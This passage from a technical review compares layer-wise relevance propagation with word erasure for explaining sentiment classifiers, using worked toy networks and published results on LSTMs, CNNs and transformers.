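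In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found active compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred next word, then how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output for another text. Without compensation, the score should fall by at least the direct contribution, since the replacement may also disrupt later layers. For most layers and texts, it fell by less. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after they replaced an earlier one's output, and some later feed-forward layers that had been lowering the score lowered it less.

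The model was trained without dropout, so this behaviour is not simply a result of being trained with parts missing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to individual attention heads and ordinary text, and describes the compensation as imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is already present in the intact model. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then weakened or reversed the signal in these core neurons by degrees and measured the contribution of later units:

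E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. E is the later unit's contribution to the right answer, "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength of the link. Of 81 later units or directions, 68 had a reliable link, and γ was negative for 52 of these. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights. They constantly oppose the core signal, so removing that signal also removes their opposition, and the answer suffers less than one would expect.

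The same work shows why erasure scores from different studies are hard to compare. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average removes a different amount of signal for each text, depending on the neuron's normal value. These experiments studied facts in large language models rather than sentiment in small classifiers. Transformer sentiment classifiers probably have the same problem, but the size of the effect may differ.

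### Relevance for hidden units without removal

LRP can also measure hidden units without erasing them because, as Arras and colleagues describe, its backward pass assigns a relevance to every neuron before it reaches the words. In the "not good" network, the two hidden units received relevances of +6 and −1. Erasing only the first lowers the negative score by 6, and erasing only the second raises it by 1, so the two methods agree exactly.

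Agreement is guaranteed in the last hidden layer, where each unit adds its value times its weight to the score. With ε close to zero, LRP assigns the unit this product, and erasure removes the same amount. In earlier layers, agreement depends on how the later units respond. Consider a unit u with the value 4 in two small networks:

- In the counterweight network, the score is u − v, where v = u/2.
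- In the backup network, the score is u + v, where v = ReLU(4 − u).

| Network | Score | Direct contribution of u | Relevance of u | Fall in score when u is erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the counterweight network, LRP passes v's relevance of −2 back to u, which leaves u with a relevance of 2, the same as its erasure effect. In the backup network, v is zero and gets no relevance, so u receives the whole score. Erasing u switches v on, which replaces u's contribution and leaves the score unchanged. LRP correctly shows that u produced the score on this input, and erasure correctly shows that the score did not depend on u, but neither method alone reveals both facts.

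Arras and colleagues tested LRP on sentiment by examining the relevance of words, so their results do not show how well LRP ranks hidden units. The closest evidence comes from a related measure, conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. Computing it involves moving the embeddings gradually from zero to their real values and adding up how much of the change in the output passes through each hidden unit. As with relevance in LRP, the scores for any layer add up to a fixed total, which for conductance is the whole change in the output.

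Dhamdhere and colleagues studied a convolutional sentiment classifier with 256 filters, or pattern detectors. For 100 inputs from the Stanford treebank, they compared several measures of each filter's importance with the fall in score when they erased that filter. The average correlation was 0.88 for conductance, 0.19 for the filter's plain activation, and 0.99 for gradient times activation, which is the hidden-unit version of gradient times input.

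That last figure is encouraging for LRP, because the epsilon rule gives the same result as gradient times activation in a ReLU network without biases. But Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that erasing one filter at a time is much like measuring a slope, which favours gradient times activation. The filters were also only one small layer away from the output layer, so the later units had little room to respond in complicated ways. The result is weak evidence about an LSTM's gates or the early layers of a transformer.

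The experiment also showed that many filters influenced each prediction, and that almost every filter supported either positive or negative sentiment but not both. Their effects partly cancelled in the final score. A signed measure such as conductance or LRP relevance can show this opposition, which activation hides because a ReLU unit's value is never negative, even when the unit lowers the class score.

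## Why can the two methods disagree about the same sentence?

LRP and erasure always agree about a classifier that only adds up the contributions of its inputs. If the score is a weighted sum without a bias,

f = Σ_i w_i · x_i

then the epsilon rule gives input i its own term, w_i · x_i, and setting x_i to zero lowers the score by the same amount. Some trained sentiment networks come close to this. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, compared erasure, the epsilon rule, gradient times input and two related methods on a very shallow network trained on IMDB. All five gave practically the same results, which suggests that each word contributed to the score almost independently of its context. In most networks, words change each other's effects, and the two methods can then give the same word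 very different numbers.

### Gradient times input as the link

Erasing an input means moving its value to zero. If the score changed along a straight line on the way, the effect would be the slope times the distance:

f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0) ≈ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The right-hand side is gradient times input, which is only an estimate because the slope can change as the input shrinks. Ancona and colleagues point out that the formula becomes exact if one replaces the slope at the actual input with the average slope between zero and that input's actual value, with all other inputs unchanged. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) describe the difference between the estimate and the exact value as a series of corrections for the curvature of the function. When one erases a whole word, these corrections also include interactions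 between the dimensions of its embedding.

The epsilon rule is connected to the same quantity. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proved that it becomes gradient times input as ε approaches zero, in networks built from weighted sums, ReLU units and max-pooling, which keeps only the highest of several values. For one hidden layer the proof is short. A hidden unit with value a_j and outgoing weight v_j contributes a_j · v_j to the score, so that is its relevance. An active ReLU unit's value equals its weighted sum, so the unit passes the fraction a_i · w_ij / a_j of its relevance to input i:

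R_i = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / a_j) · a_j · v_j = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · v_j

The hidden value a_j cancels out, leaving the input times the slope of the score. The same happens at every layer of a deeper network. An inactive ReLU unit has zero relevance and zero slope, and max-pooling passes relevance and slope back only to the unit with the largest value. The result still holds with biases, as long as the sums that the rule divides by include them.

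In a network of this kind, LRP therefore estimates the effect of erasure, and its error depends on how much the slope changes as the input goes to zero. In other networks, the two methods are less closely related. Ancona and colleagues showed that the epsilon rule replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. The two are equal for a ReLU, but for tanh at an input of 4, the ratio is 0.25 and the slope is 0.0013.

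The ratio of output to input is especially troublesome for the sigmoid, which keeps an LSTM's gates between 0 and 1. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so the ratio grows without limit as the input approaches zero. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule concentrated relevance on a few pixels in images of handwritten digits when the network used sigmoids. This problem doesn't arise in the sentiment LSTM because signal-take-all assigns no relevance to the gates.

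The layer-wise relevance propagation rules for products and normalisation layers match gradient times input only in the modified networks of Arras and colleagues, which hold certain quantities constant. Those quantities can change in the original network, which erasure uses.

### A unit that switches off

In the "not good" network, LRP and erasing one word at a time both give "not" a relevance of +7, but LRP gives "good" −2 and erasure gives it −1.

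The gap comes from the unit h1 = ReLU(2·good − not). When both words are present, h1 is 1 and lowers the negative score by 1. As the input for "good" falls from 1 to 0, h1 reaches 0 at the halfway point, and the negative score rises from 5 to 6. The unit then stays off, so reducing the input further has no effect. The slope of the negative score is therefore −2 over the first half and 0 over the second. Erasure gives the average, −1, while LRP uses the slope of −2 for the whole distance, as if h1 could keep falling to −1.

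The word "not" has no such gap. Both hidden units stay active until its input reaches zero, so the slope stays at 7.

Both numbers for "good" are correct, but they measure different things. The −2 is the part of the network's score of 5 that is attributed to "good", while the −1 comes from comparing the score with and without the word. Removing "good" also removes part of the +7 for "not", because there is no longer any praise for "not" to negate.

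### Redundant praise

A review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful" may be clearly positive without either one. Let a and b be 1 when these words are present, and let the positive score be

f = tanh(2a + 2b)

The score is tanh(4), or 0.999, with both words and tanh(2), or 0.964, with only one. The epsilon rule divides the 0.999 equally, giving each word about 0.50. Erasing either word lowers the score by only 0.035, and gradient times input assigns each word even less, 0.003.

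All three methods multiply the same weight by a slope of the same curve, but they take the slope from different parts of it. LRP uses the average slope between 0 and 4, which includes the steep initial rise. Erasure uses the average slope between 2 and 4, where the curve is almost flat, and gradient times input uses the slope at exactly 4. The erasure result correctly shows that removing the second word barely changes the score. But reading 0.035 as each word's contribution would suggest that neither word mattered, even though erasing both lowers the score to zero.

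LRP's even split also depends on how the network produces the flattening. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example of a small ReLU network that behaves like

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

When both words are present, the score is 1, and erasing either one alone does not change it. The ReLU unit is off, so the epsilon rule passes no relevance back through it and assigns the whole score to the bias. LRP, erasure and gradient times input therefore all give each word zero, even though erasing both words lowers the score from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues propose, gives each word 0.5 if the reference input is an empty text.

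Some redundancy comes only from converting scores into probabilities. Suppose that two words in a two-class network each add 2 to the difference between the scores, and nothing else contributes. The probability of the positive class is then 98%. Erasing one word halves the difference between the scores, from 4 to 2, but lowers the probability by only 10 percentage points, to 88%. For this reason, Shrikumar and colleagues recommended in 2016 explaining the values before the final softmax. Using those values helps erasure too, but it doesn't address redundancy inside the network.

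Ancona and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their digit images when they compared erasure with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages the slopes as all inputs grow together from zero to their actual values. Like LRP without biases, it divides up a fixed total. They deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them. Erasure's ranking changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 deletions the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Ancona and colleagues suggest that many white pixels in the same area were individually unimportant but mattered together.

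### A silenced unit

LRP can also miss a word that erasure finds. Consider a unit that responds to praise unless "not" is present:

f = ReLU(2·good − 3·not)

For "not good", the weighted sum is −1, so the score is 0. There is no relevance to pass back, so LRP gives both words zero. Erasing "good" leaves the score at 0, but erasing "not" raises it to 2, which gives "not" an importance of −2.

LRP's result fairly describes a score of zero, because no word contributed to it, but it does not explain why the score is so low. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) point out that a ReLU unit can carry information by being off, and that gradients cannot show this. The epsilon rule cannot show it either, since it equals gradient times input in such networks. Negation may often work this way, by preventing a response to a positive word. LRP would then show "not" as important only if some other unit responded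 to it directly, as h2 does in the "not good" network.

### Products and gates

An LSTM can use a gate to weaken a word's effect on the score. Suppose "good" adds a signal of 2 to the positive score, and a gate scales that signal by 0.9 normally but by 0.2 after "not". The score for "not good" is then 0.2 · 2 = 0.4. LRP's signal-take-all rule assigns all 0.4 to "good" and nothing to "not". Erasing "not" raises the score to 1.8, so erasure gives "not" an importance of −1.4. The methods disagree because LRP in effect divides the score with the gate fixed at 0.2, whereas erasing "not" changes the gate to 0.9.

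A different rule for products would give different numbers, so comparisons between LRP and erasure on recurrent networks require caution. Ancona and colleagues also tested an LSTM on IMDB, but they used the ordinary gradient for products. In 2019, Arras and colleagues objected that this choice breaks conservation and called the results for recurrent networks inconclusive.

With more than two factors, the rule that splits relevance equally runs into a further problem. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues multiply three inputs with the values 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. A network can do this in two ways, and AttnLRP's rule for products gives a different result for each:

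| Method | Computed as (2 · 3) · 4 | Computed as 2 · (3 · 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 6, 6, 12 | 12, 6, 6 |
| Signal-take-all, with 4 as the signal | 0, 0, 24 | 0, 0, 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |
| Erasure | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |

In the first network, the input 4 gets half of the 24, and the product of the other two inputs gets the other half, which they share. In the second network, the input 2 gets half instead. Signal-take-all gives the same answer in both networks, but someone must first decide which input is the signal, and the function alone does not determine that.

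Erasing any one of the three inputs reduces the product from 24 to zero, so each has an importance of 24. The importances add up to 72, three times the score, because erasure assigns the full loss to each necessary input instead of dividing the score among them.

### Two networks that compute the same function

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced implementation invariance, the requirement that networks that compute the same function get the same explanation. The three-factor example violates this requirement. One reason for the requirement is that training could have produced either of two such networks, depending on the random starting values. If their explanations differ, the difference reflects a detail of the networks' internal arrangement that has no effect on any prediction.

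Erasure meets the requirement because it uses only the network's outputs for the full and the reduced input. Two equivalent networks therefore get the same result, as long as both receive the same reduced input. Gradients also meet it, since they describe how the output responds to the input. LRP does not meet it in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that conservation defines LRP through the network's chain of calculations, and two equivalent networks can have different chains.

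Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated this with two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks always give the same output, which is 1 when x1 = 3 and x2 = 1. If LRP leaves the biases out of its denominators, x1 and x2 receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. If LRP includes the biases, as in the epsilon rule that Arras and colleagues used for the sentiment LSTM, the relevances are 3 and −1 in both networks. They must match because the rule then equals gradient times input. The example is a good argument against leaving out the biases, but it does not show that the epsilon rule fails in ReLU networks.

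Rules that pass on only positive contributions fail more seriously. Suppose the "not good" network also takes the word "film" as input, through two identical units with weights of +10 and −10 in the negative score. Their contributions always cancel, so "film" cannot affect any prediction. Erasure and the epsilon rule both give it zero. The α1β0 rule ignores the −10 and divides the score of 5 in proportion to the positive contributions, 6 from "not" and 10 from "film", so "film" receives about 3.1 and "not" about 1.9.

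*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) demonstrated this on a large image network with a similar rule. Each test image contained several pictures, and the output for a class was connected to only one of them. Adding a layer that left the network's function unchanged moved nearly all the relevance to the disconnected pictures. This result also breaks a more basic requirement, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls Dummy, that an input that never affects the output should get a score of zero.

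To see how much the order of multiplication matters, You et al. built two attention networks that classify handwritten digits. They left out the softmax, so attention was just a product of queries, keys and values, and the order of multiplication did not affect the output. One network multiplied queries by keys first, and the other multiplied keys by values first. Both had the same weights and classified 85% of the digits correctly.

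AttnLRP's relevances for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79. A method that met the requirement would have reached 1, as erasure and integrated gradients did. AttnLRP also had almost no correlation with erasure, at 0.07 in one network and −0.07 in the other. But integrated gradients, which met the requirement, had a correlation of −0.37 with erasure, so meeting the requirement does not make a method agree with erasure.

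This experiment tests only the equal split, not LRP as a whole. An ordinary transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, so they cannot be reordered, and You and colleagues could not run the same test on BERT. They only suggest that standard attention may have the same weakness. For a user with one trained sentiment classifier, the practical danger is probably that its relevances partly reflect design details, which would matter most when comparing explanations across networks.

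### Why one number per word is not enough

Some disagreement would remain even with ideal rules, because one score per word cannot describe the effect of every possible removal. In the "not good" network, the scores that match removing each word alone are +7 and −1, which add up to 6, but removing both words has an effect of 5.

Ancona and colleagues generalized this with a property called sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every group of n inputs, their scores add up to the effect of removing the whole group. Erasure always satisfies it for single inputs. The epsilon rule satisfies it for the full set of inputs if the network has no biases or multiplications and its activation functions are zero at zero. None of the five methods they studied can satisfy it for groups of every size unless the network behaves like a weighted sum.

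The choice between erasure and LRP therefore depends on what one wants to know. A hotel manager who wants to know whether a review would still be classified as negative without its remark about the breakfast can test this directly by erasing the remark. LRP is better suited to a researcher who wants to see how positive and negative words combined to produce a score, because its relevance values approximately add up to that score.

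Shapley values are a compromise that averages many erasures. To compute them, one starts with an empty text, adds the words in some order, and records how much each word changes the score. A word's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. The values always add up to the difference between the score of the full text and that of the empty one.

| Example | LRP | Erasure | Shapley values |
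|---|---|---|---|
| "Not good" network ("not", "good") | 7, −2 | 7, −1 | 6.5, −1.5 |
| Redundant praise, tanh version | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.035, 0.035 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Silenced unit ("not", "good") | 0, 0 | −2, 0 | −1, 1 |
| 2 · 3 · 4 | 6, 6, 12 or 12, 6, 6 | 24, 24, 24 | 8, 8, 8 |

For the silenced unit, the Shapley values show that "good" would have added 2 without "not"; the other two methods do not show this. AttnLRP justifies its equal split on the grounds that half each is the Shapley value for a product of two factors, but the last row shows that applying the split twice does not give the Shapley value for a product of three.

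Exact Shapley values need the classifier's score for every subset of the words, which is over a million subsets for a 20-word sentence. Many of those subsets are also unlike any text the classifier saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, raise both concerns. They also consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3, the Shapley values are 0.5 each, while integrated gradients gives the whole 1 to the smaller input because it sets the result. They call it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

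## What have the methods shown about how classifiers read sentiment?

The most systematic evidence on how a sentiment LSTM combines words comes from phrases built to test it. In 2019, Arras and colleagues took the 50 words that the network with 46.3% accuracy scored as most positive and the 50 it scored as most negative. They combined these with negators such as "never" and amplifiers such as "very", using only the 8 of 39 negators and 29 of 69 amplifiers that the network labeled neutral on their own. They then used LRP to explain the class the network predicted for each phrase.

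In the table, "not", "very", "good" and "bad" each stand for a group of similar words.

| Phrase | Predicted class | Average relevances | Phrases averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | negative | "not" 2.5, "good" −1.4 | 213 |
| "very good" | very positive | "very" 1.1, "good" 4.5 | 347 |
| "very bad" | very negative | "very" 0.8, "bad" 4.3 | 173 |
| "not very good" | negative | "not" 2.7, "very" −0.3, "good" −2.0 | 1,745 |

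When a phrase negates praise, the negator supports the negative label and the positive word counts against it, as in the hand-built "not good" network. An amplifier's score has the same sign as that of the word it strengthens, but in the two-word phrases it is less than a fifth of the total. In "not very good", both "very" and "good" count against the negative label.

These averages cover only phrases that the network handled as intended. It labelled 60% of all the negated positive words negative, 26% neutral and 14% positive. Arras and colleagues dropped every negator that produced a negative label less than 40% of the time. That left "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor", so the first row of the table does not include "not". Amplifiers worked less often, turning 29% of the positive words very positive and 24% of the negative words very negative.

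The network misclassified nearly all phrases of negated criticism, such as "not bad". It labelled 81% of them negative, 18% very negative and only 1% neutral, so Arras and colleagues left them out of the averages. They suggest that such phrases are rarer in the training data.

### A negator's sign depends on the words after it

The 2017 study gives better evidence than the averages that the network combines words. Arras and colleagues explained whole sentences with "very negative" as the target class. "Not" and "n't" had positive relevance before words such as "worth", "surprises", "funny" and "good", but negative relevance before "waste" and "horrible". A fixed score cannot change sign, so if LRP describes the network correctly, the network must be using the context. The averages do not show this, because a classifier that gave every word a fixed score could also assign 2.5 to "never" and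 −1.4 to a word of praise.

The negator's negative relevance before "horrible" is compatible with the network's failure on negated criticism, because a negator can lower the score for "very negative" without lowering it enough to change the label. Lowering that score is also sometimes a mistake. In "do n't waste your money", the negator counted against "very negative", although the negation is part of the criticism.

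### Testing an explanation with variants of a sentence

LRP gave "fails" strongly negative relevance in "it never fails to engage us" when the target was "very positive". Arras and colleagues followed up with shorter variants in 2019. The network correctly classified "never engages us" and labelled "fails to engage us" negative.

The network also wrongly labelled "ecks this one off your must-see list" (the first letters are missing in the data) very positive, apparently because of "must-see". In phrases written to test this, it labelled "a must-see film" very positive too. Putting "neither" in front made the label negative, but putting "never" in front left it very positive, although "never" had worked as a negator with "engages".

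The coloured sentence was a guide to which words to vary, but the labels of these variants are evidence about the network whether or not LRP is faithful. They show that "never" had different effects in different phrases. Replacing "fails" with a milder word would have directly tested whether "fails" overpowered "never", but none of the variants did this. Two sentences also cannot show how often the network makes such errors.

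### Word lists and position in the sentence

In 2017, Arras and colleagues ranked the words of all 2,210 test sentences by their relevance to the class "very positive". The top ten were "funnier", "charm", "polished", "gorgeous", "excellent", "screen", "honest", "wall", "confidence" and "perfectly". The bottom ten were "wrong", "n't", "forgettable", "shame", "little", "predictable", "overblown", "trying", "lacking" and "nonsense".

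Most words at both ends of the list fit the target class. "Wall" is an exception, but it was also second in the squared-gradient ranking, so the network probably responds strongly to it in at least one context. The ranking seems to treat each occurrence of a word separately, in which case one unusual sentence could put a word on the list.

Arras and colleagues divided each of the 1,104 sentences with at least 19 words into ten equal parts and added up the absolute relevances in each part. For every target class except "neutral", most of the relevance fell in the second half of the sentence. They suggest that reviewers tend to describe the film first and judge it at the end.

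The lopsided results for the classes other than "neutral" support the explanation based on how people write over one based on fading memory. An LSTM's relevance can shrink with distance from the last word it processes, but the second LSTM in this network finishes at the first word, so fading alone should favour both ends of a sentence about equally. That is roughly what happened for "neutral". However, the two LSTMs also behaved differently for reasons that Arras and colleagues could not explain. Moving the verdict to the start of the same sentences would test the explanation more directly.

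### The words that erasure finds

Li and colleagues ranked words by how much erasing them affected the model's score for the correct label, on average. In their bidirectional LSTM, the highest scores went to "masterpiece" (104), "sweetest" (47), "dreadful" (44), "stillborn" (21) and "pathetic" (17). "Pet", "moot" and "breezes" appear further down, among many obvious sentiment words. The average for a rare word may come from very few sentences, and the paper does not mention a minimum.

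The words with the most negative scores, which point to likely mistakes, suggested four patterns of error:

| What misled the network | Example | Erased word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentiment word describes the film's content | "evokes shame among all who are party to it" (positive) | "shame" | −0.84 |
| The context reverses a word's usual sentiment | "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" (very positive) | "bonehead" | −0.82 |
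| The praise is unreal or ironic | "i should be enjoying this" (negative) | "enjoying" | −0.81 |
| The sentence concedes a point before its verdict | "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" (negative) | "pleasing" | −0.72 |

In each case, the network seems to have given a word its usual sentiment when that sentiment didn't fit the sentence. The table lists kinds of mistake, but Li and colleagues did not count how many errors were of each kind.

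Their list also contains cases that fit none of the four. Erasing "captivating" from "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners" helped, with a score of −0.76, although the word is praise and the correct label is positive. This is probably because the scale has five points. If "captivating" led the network to predict "very positive", erasing it would make plain "positive" more likely. "Entertaining", "exuberantly" and "fascinating" also have negative scores in other positive sentences, as does "mess" in a negative one. These words may have caused errors in the predicted strength of the sentiment but not its direction, so a negative erasure score does not always mean that the network misinterpreted a word.

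### Do LSTMs rely more on sentiment words than plain networks do?

Li and colleagues concluded that the bidirectional LSTM was more sensitive to sentiment words than the one-directional LSTM, which was in turn more sensitive than the plain recurrent network. They attribute this to the gates, which may help an LSTM to focus on such words. Most of the scores they selected fit this order:

| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | One-directional LSTM | Plain network |
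|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| "worst" | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| "disaster" | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| "love" | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| "hated" | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

Dividing by S confounds the comparison, however, because it raises the scores of more confident networks. If erasing "wonderful" lowers the log-odds of the correct label by 3 in every network, the score is about 17 for a network that originally gave that label a probability of 99%, 5.3 for one that gave it 70%, and 1.3 for one that gave it 10%.

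The networks with higher scores were also more accurate, and a more accurate network usually gives the correct label a higher probability. This greater confidence could explain some or all of the difference in scores. That is an inference from the formula, since Li and colleagues did not report the probabilities needed to check it.

Word rankings within each network depend less on its overall confidence, and they show a smaller contrast between the networks. The plain network's top ten also consists almost entirely of sentiment words, and "masterpiece", "dreadful" and "pathetic" are in the top ten of all three networks. Li and colleagues found that the LSTMs gave weight to an exclamation mark and the plain network did not, but only in one example. A fair comparison would use undivided changes in log-odds, on sentences where all the networks start with similar confidence.

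### Sentences that both papers explain

Two treebank sentences, both labelled very positive, appear in both the 2016 erasure paper and the 2017 LRP paper. In one of them, "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre", LRP gave "worthy" positive relevance for the "very positive" class and "difficult" negative relevance. Erasing "difficult" in Li and colleagues' network had a score of −0.72, meaning that the negative log-probability of the correct label fell by 72%. A fall of that size would, for example, raise the label's probability from 30% to 71%. By both methods, then, "difficult" counted against the correct class, although it describes the genre and not the film.

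The other sentence is "it's a good film – not a classic, but odd, entertaining and authentic". Arras and colleagues note that "entertaining" has positive relevance, while Li and colleagues report that erasing "not" helped the classifier, with a score of −0.74. These findings are compatible but concern different words.

The longer lists also overlap. "Shame", "overblown" and "n't" are among LRP's ten least relevant words for "very positive", and all three also appear on the list of words whose erasure helped the bidirectional LSTM. This overlap suggests that the two networks learned similar associations, which is plausible because they trained on the same treebank. It is weaker evidence that the methods agree, because each was applied to a different network.

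### Other review classifiers

Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, applied LRP to a convolutional network that classified short Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 95% accuracy. The network's filters covered three, four or five neighbouring words. In one negative review, LRP highlighted "no stars" as a phrase, while the gradient highlighted only "no".

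They also tested the relevances by erasing embedding dimensions, starting with those most relevant to the true class in each review. The table shows the accuracy after the erasures.

| Dimensions erased | Positive reviews, at random | Positive reviews, by LRP | Negative reviews, at random | Negative reviews, by LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 44.5% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 100 | 96.3% | 6.7% | 96.6% | 97.7% |
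| 150 | 92.7% | 2.1% | 92.4% | 95.7% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that LRP is better at finding relevant features, but this experiment supports that conclusion only for positive reviews. For negative reviews, erasing the dimensions LRP ranked most relevant harmed classification no more than erasing random ones, and eventually harmed it less. LRP may have picked out the wrong dimensions for the negative class. The network could also be labeling a review negative whenever it finds no praise, but random erasure harmed both classes about equally, which counts against that explanation.

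LRP identified important filters better than the gradient did. Erasing the seven filters with the highest LRP relevance lowered accuracy on the Yelp reviews to 59.7%, compared with 63.0% when the filters were chosen by gradient and 99.3% when they were chosen at random.

Gholizadeh and Zhou's *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2021), another study of Yelp reviews, lists words from the two methods side by side. Gholizadeh and Zhou explained a support vector machine (SVM) that classifies a review from the average of its word embeddings. They erased words from its input one at a time. For LRP they needed a neural network, so they trained a convolutional one to imitate the SVM's predictions.

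Six words, including "mediocre", "pathetic" and "lackluster", were in the top ten for bad reviews under both LRP and erasure, and the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.67. LRP's top word was "laid", which has no obvious link to bad service. Erasure also gave it a high score, 0.86 on a scale where the top word scores 1, so its high rank probably comes from the classifiers or the reviews rather than from LRP. The two methods explained different models, so the correlation does not measure how well they would agree on the same model.

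Negated criticism also caused errors. Both the SVM and the convolutional network labelled a five-star review bad although its writer had "never had a bad meal or poor service". LRP even ranked "not disappointed" among the most relevant phrases for a bad review. The SVM could hardly have avoided such errors, because averaging the embeddings discards word order, and the convolutional network was trained on the SVM's predictions.

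### Pairs of words in a transformer

A transformer can handle a phrase like "never fails" correctly and still get a confusing explanation. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The classifier labelled it positive, and masking "never" made the label negative. Methods that score single words scored both "never" and "fails" as positive, which hides that they are positive only as a pair.

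Suppose the positive score is 3 with both words, −2 without "never", −1 without "fails" and 1 without either. Erasing "never" lowers the score by 5 and erasing "fails" lowers it by 4, so each word looks like praise. The effect of the pair as a pair is

3 − (−2) − (−1) + 1 = 7

which is more than either word's own effect. Kang and colleagues' method finds such groups by masking many different sets of words and fitting a formula with a few terms for single words and groups. With their settings, a 120-word review needs roughly 27,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 121 for erasing one word at a time. In a test that removed the most influential words from reviews, the method did about as well as methods that consider only pairs, so larger groups may matter little for sentiment.

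Even a score for the pair "not good" does not show how the network computes the negation. The network might weaken its representation of "good" or build a new representation of "not good", and LRP or erasure could give the same word scores in either case. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares these two possibilities in language models, though not for sentiment. It examines which words the attention layers make more likely after a phrase of the form "not Y". These included words related to the negated meaning, most often at layer 14, which supports the possibility that the network builds a new representation.

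### Shortcuts and emotions in recent models

Classifiers can also rely on surface patterns that happen to go with a label in the training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for these shortcuts with a variant of erasure that rewrites a text instead of blanking out part of it. One language model proposes patterns, and statistical tests keep those associated with a label. A language model then edits each pattern out of a text while preserving the meaning, and a pattern counts as a shortcut if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

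On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, BERT relied on 9 of the 10 patterns tested. On the two-class treebank and IMDB, the procedure found no shortcuts. This is somewhat reassuring about sentiment classifiers, but the procedure tests only patterns that the language model proposed. Because the edits must preserve the meaning, it also cannot detect the errors that Li and colleagues found, in which a real sentiment word causes the network to misclassify the text.

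In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) applied erasure to hidden states in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They found directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, and removed all of them at one layer while the models classified tweets and film reviews. Removing seven random directions hardly affected accuracy on the tweets, but it also changed the hidden states much less than removing the emotion directions did. They therefore ran a second test, removing only enough of the emotion directions to match the size of the random change.

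| Model and texts | Loss from full removal (percentage points) | Extra loss over random removal of matched size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 9.3 | 2.4 |
| 3B, tweets | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.5B, film reviews | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 3B, film reviews | 4.2 | 0.6 |

The extra losses on tweets remained statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, while those on film reviews did not. The two tests on film reviews also used different samples. The emotion directions contain 41% to 67% of the direction that separates positive from negative texts, so the losses may come from removing sentiment in general rather than emotion in particular.

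The matched test is also weak. The size of the change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so the paper's averages imply that matching left about 60% of the emotion component in place in the smaller model and about 80% in the larger one. The small losses on film reviews therefore do not show that the models make little use of emotion when classifying those reviews.

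## Which method finds the decisive words better in direct tests?

On single sentences, LRP and erasure have found the decisive words about equally well, provided that LRP used a suitable rule for products. On longer texts, LRP has mostly done better than erasing one word at a time, but those tests also differ from the sentence tests in ways other than length. Most of the evidence comes from deletion tests, and the rest comes from tasks where the experimenters knew, at least roughly, which words should be relevant.

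### How a deletion test works

A deletion test removes the words of a text in the order an explanation ranks them, and reruns the classifier after each removal. If the most relevant words are removed first, a good ranking makes the target class's score fall quickly. With the least relevant words removed first, the score should stay high for as long as possible, and may even rise because the first words removed count against the class.

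Let f_0 be the score for the full text and f_k the score after k removals. The average score over K removals is

A = (1/K) · Σ_k f_k

and the area over the curve is the average fall in the score, f_0 − A. A good ranking gives a large area when the most relevant words go first and a small one when the least relevant go first. The difference between the two orders combines both results:

Δ = A(least relevant first) − A(most relevant first)

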